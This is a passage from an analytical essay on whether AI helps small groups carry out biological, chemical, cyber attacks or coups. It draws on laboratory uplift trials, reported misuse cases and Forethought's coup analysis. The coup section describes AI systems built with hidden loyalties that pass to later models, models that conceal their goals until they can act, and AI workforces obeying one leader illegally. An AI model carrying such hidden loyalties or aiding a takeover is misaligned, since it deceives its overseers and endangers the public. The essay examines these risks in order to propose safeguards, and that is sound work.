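Researchers disagree about why the novices did so poorly. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which text can't convey. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, trades that people learn by failing repeatedly beside someone experienced. If this explanation is right, better answers to written questions would help only a little. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because they could watch someone do the work.

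Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that inexperience is a weak safeguard because some kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial supports them on one point. Of the novices with only the internet, 55 percent mastered a technique that the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor.

The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's organisers, told the Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Novices usually could not spot the mistakes, though an expert might have.

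Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (November 2026) tried to separate the two explanations in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reading the participants' notebooks and conversations. They examined one core task in which participants had to make some choices at a computer before starting the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them (21 percent) succeeded in the laboratory, which made poor practical skill look like the main obstacle.

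The notebooks, however, showed that many people had requested the right materials along with wrong ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people started the practical work with choices that could have succeeded. If all 12 successes came from these 29, their success rate in the practical work was 41 percent.

So bad advice explains part of the failure. The 29 participants who started correctly succeeded at a rate of 41 percent. If all 60 who requested materials had done the same, about 25 would have passed this task instead of 12. That may be an overestimate, because the 29 may have been more careful than the others. Even at that rate, more than half would have failed, and the other core tasks would still have remained.

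Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect newer trials to find greater uplift.

Trial results have varied with the age of the model. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) describes a small 2024 trial by Anthropic that found no sign that AI helped with basic laboratory procedures. When the company later gave people two days to write a hypothetical weapons plan, those with its Claude 4 models scored higher and made fewer serious errors than those with only the internet. The two trials set different tasks, so the change can't all be attributed to the models.

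Trials like these lag behind the technology. Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to set up, and METR notes that companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. By December 2026 its results were more than fifteen months old.

Newer models still have trouble with laboratory judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a point where the scientists had to choose the next experiment. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. The test is small, each agent had one try at each task, and the criteria reflect what the laboratory did, so a sensible alternative could lose marks. The agents chose better after a one-sentence hint, which suggests they had the knowledge but didn't apply it. An experienced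 scientist could give such a hint, but a novice wouldn't know which one to give.

### Whether Aum would have done better

Aum Shinrikyo's plotters were not novices and had years to work, so eight-week trials of undergraduates may understate how much a model would have helped them. METR says future trials still need to study how much models help teams of experts, and it expects those trials to be much harder to run.

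A model would also have eased the sect's trade-off between secrecy and skill. Kempkey and colleagues point out that AI offers the adaptability of human guidance with the security of working alone. Secrecy is greatest when the model runs on the group's own computers, since the developer of a public service can see the questions.

A model that gives confident wrong answers would have served the sect badly, because its leader already heard too much good news. Better advice would probably have improved the sect's science, but not enough to make the biological programme work, because advice could not supply the effective agent that the programme never obtained. The chemical programme had already produced a weapon, so modest help there is more worrying.

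People who already have skill and a laboratory may gain the most from AI. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents let experts test and improve far more designs than before. The cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026 mostly fit this pattern. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, the company disrupted five attempts to use Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons. These included a researcher's planning of experiments over several weeks and work on grant applications linked to a military institute and a state-associated laboratory. Anthropic estimated that the researcher got only limited uplift, partly because its classifiers had blocked access to the more capable models.

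These were not small groups without a state's resources. But a company's list of its most notable cases would probably leave out clumsy novices, and it can't include anyone who used an open-weight model.

### The cooperation that coups require

The second premise depends on replacing people as well as supplying skill. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the strongest argument that AI could replace people. It starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, strike or warn somebody.

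Some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. But even a coup that small requires many people to join the plot, and any of them could report it. If a coup needs forty officers and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, there is only a 13 percent chance that all forty stay silent. If AI systems could do the work of 36 of them, the chance that the remaining four stay silent would be 81 percent.

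Davidson and his co-authors consider AI that is better than top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They stress that this goes far beyond the AI of 2025. They identify three things that would make a coup more likely if such systems existed.

The first is an AI workforce that is loyal to one leader. A government might buy military robots in a hurry during a crisis and train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority. Some robots might then follow an illegal order, even if no one who wrote the rules was planning a coup.

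AI systems could also appear to serve the public while secretly working for someone else. The head of an AI company could order its AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to later ones and eventually to military systems. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their goals until they get a chance to act on them.

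The remaining danger is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might control capabilities that nobody else has and use them to design weapons, hack into military robots or plan a political takeover. Unlike the other two dangers, this one doesn't require AI to be working throughout the army or the government.

Replacing people with AI leaves fewer possible informers and also makes the workforce's decisions less independent. Each of forty officers decides separately whether to help with a coup, and one may refuse out of conscience, but forty copies of one model will probably all respond the same way. If the developer has successfully trained the model to refuse, the plotters lose their whole workforce, but if someone has corrupted it, every copy will work for them. Much of the protection that used to come from many individuals would then depend on how a few people train and check a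 model.

### Safeguards, and who the plotters would be

Forethought therefore recommends that developers write rules against helping with coups, train their models to follow them, and let independent groups test whether the models comply. Developers should also audit models for secret loyalties by examining the training data and code as well as the models' behaviour, and their security should hold even against their own senior executives. Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup.

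Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power, but they argue that some are beyond one person's control, such as terms of service that the software itself enforces. They also think that leaders may consider a coup only when they see a clear opportunity, so safeguards could prevent an attempt by removing the opportunity.

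On this account, the most likely plotters are the heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. They already have access to the most powerful systems and don't need to recruit an insider. A head of state isn't part of a small group in the sense used here, because he or she has the resources of a state. The executives of an AI company come closer to being one, but they have billions of dollars, the best models and the computers to run them.

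A militant cell has none of these advantages. It could download an open-weight model, but so could the army it hopes to defeat. A publicly available model can't give a few people the exclusive access that would make them stronger than everyone else. AI may therefore free the leaders of powerful institutions from needing other people's cooperation long before it does the same for people outside those institutions.

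Restricting a powerful model to a few people makes it harder for outsiders to misuse, but it concentrates the capability in the way that worries Forethought. As a compromise, Forethought proposes sharing capabilities with several independent organisations. Each new partner also adds people who might leak access, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview.

The short lag between closed and open models limits how long anyone can keep an advantage. Forethought warns that this could change if AI takes over AI research, because the leading project might then improve much faster than its rivals.

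### What AI doesn't supply

Kempkey and colleagues think AI is likely to increase both the number of attacks that non-state groups attempt and the share that succeed, though they also judge that "major barriers to carrying out an attack remain". They are more cautious about how much damage attacks would do, because physical obstacles limit it. They assume throughout that such groups get capable AI, and they judge the direction of change, not its size.

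Some of the barriers are material, since a model can't produce enriched uranium or carry ammunition over a border. These barriers are weaker in biology, because ordinary laboratories use much of the same equipment and supplies as weapons work. In the autumn of 2026 the United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA to deter bioterrorism, and experts gave them tempered praise, according to Homeland Security Newswire. If AI makes skill less scarce, preventing misuse will have to rely more on checks on suppliers.

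Organisational barriers are falling more slowly than the second premise suggests. Kempkey and colleagues think AI could one day help armed groups build the networks that have taken decades of training, weapons deliveries and funding, but they are least confident in this possibility because there is little evidence for it. So far, armed groups still seem to learn mostly from people. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and to 260 in the first half of 2023. Kempkey and colleagues say that human skill, not AI knowledge, has spread from conflict zones. Reports that cartel members joined Ukraine's foreign legion for drone training came after the rise, so they can't explain most of it.

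AI affects motive less directly than it affects the other barriers. David Manheim, a researcher who studies large-scale risks, told Transformer that "most people don't want to do terrorism". Amodei's warning depends on how many people would want to kill millions if it were easy. Nobody knows that number, because the difficulty may have deterred some of them from trying.

Modest help from AI could still matter. If AI doubled the number of attempts and raised the success rate by a factor of 1.32, the laboratory trial's estimate for its core tasks, there would be about 2.6 times as many successful attacks. The total would still be small if almost nobody tries now and almost everyone who tries fails. The increase would be more alarming for a kind of attack that already succeeds fairly often.

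Neighbours restrain a group that depends on them, and a coup leader who depends on soldiers has to consider what they will refuse to do. Replacing these people with AI makes either plan easier to carry out, and it also removes that restraint, which makes brutality easier.

### Digital and physical harm

The third premise comes closest to being true for cyberattacks, which most of the physical shortages don't limit. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports the company's view that elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills, and that lone individuals can now create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier.

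Aguirre and colleagues' trial appears to contradict this. Nearly all participants failed the harder simulated attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the success rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants, and it helped novices most at the beginning. Safeguards also slowed people down, since half of those with AI had requests refused.

But the trial ended in January 2026 and tested 2025 models, mainly as assistants to a person. Later models have completed entire simulated attacks by themselves. When a model can do the work, its user's skill matters much less, so a trial of assisted novices may understate the danger. A physical attack still needs somebody to do the work by hand. GovAI expects that automation may eventually reach laboratories too, which would make the trials of novices less relevant to biology as well.

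Failure also matters less on a computer, where most failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. In a laboratory, each attempt uses up time and materials, and buying more materials gives suppliers another chance to notice the group.

### Help for defenders

Defenders can use the same models, and many of them have more staff and materials. If success depends on skill, materials and staff multiplied together, an improvement in skill helps most those who already have the other two. A government laboratory with a hundred scientists and plenty of supplies will usually gain more from a good model than a small group working in a flat. This counts against the idea that AI favours small groups in general, but an attacker needs to succeed only once, so the defenders' larger gains may not prevent an attack.

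The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up work on vaccines and medicines and to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that it will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra hopes AI will speed up the discovery of treatments. RAND also warns that no single safeguard will be enough, and recommends combining restrictions on access, screening of orders for materials a weapon would need, detection of misuse, and measures to deter and respond to attacks.

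But defence is slower in the physical world than in software. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, provided their owners install it. A new vaccine has to pass trials, be manufactured and reach people one at a time. A model that designs the vaccine in an afternoon does not by itself shorten any of those stages. The need for tacit knowledge and materials holds back the defender's laboratory as well as the attacker's, although the defender can ask for help openly.
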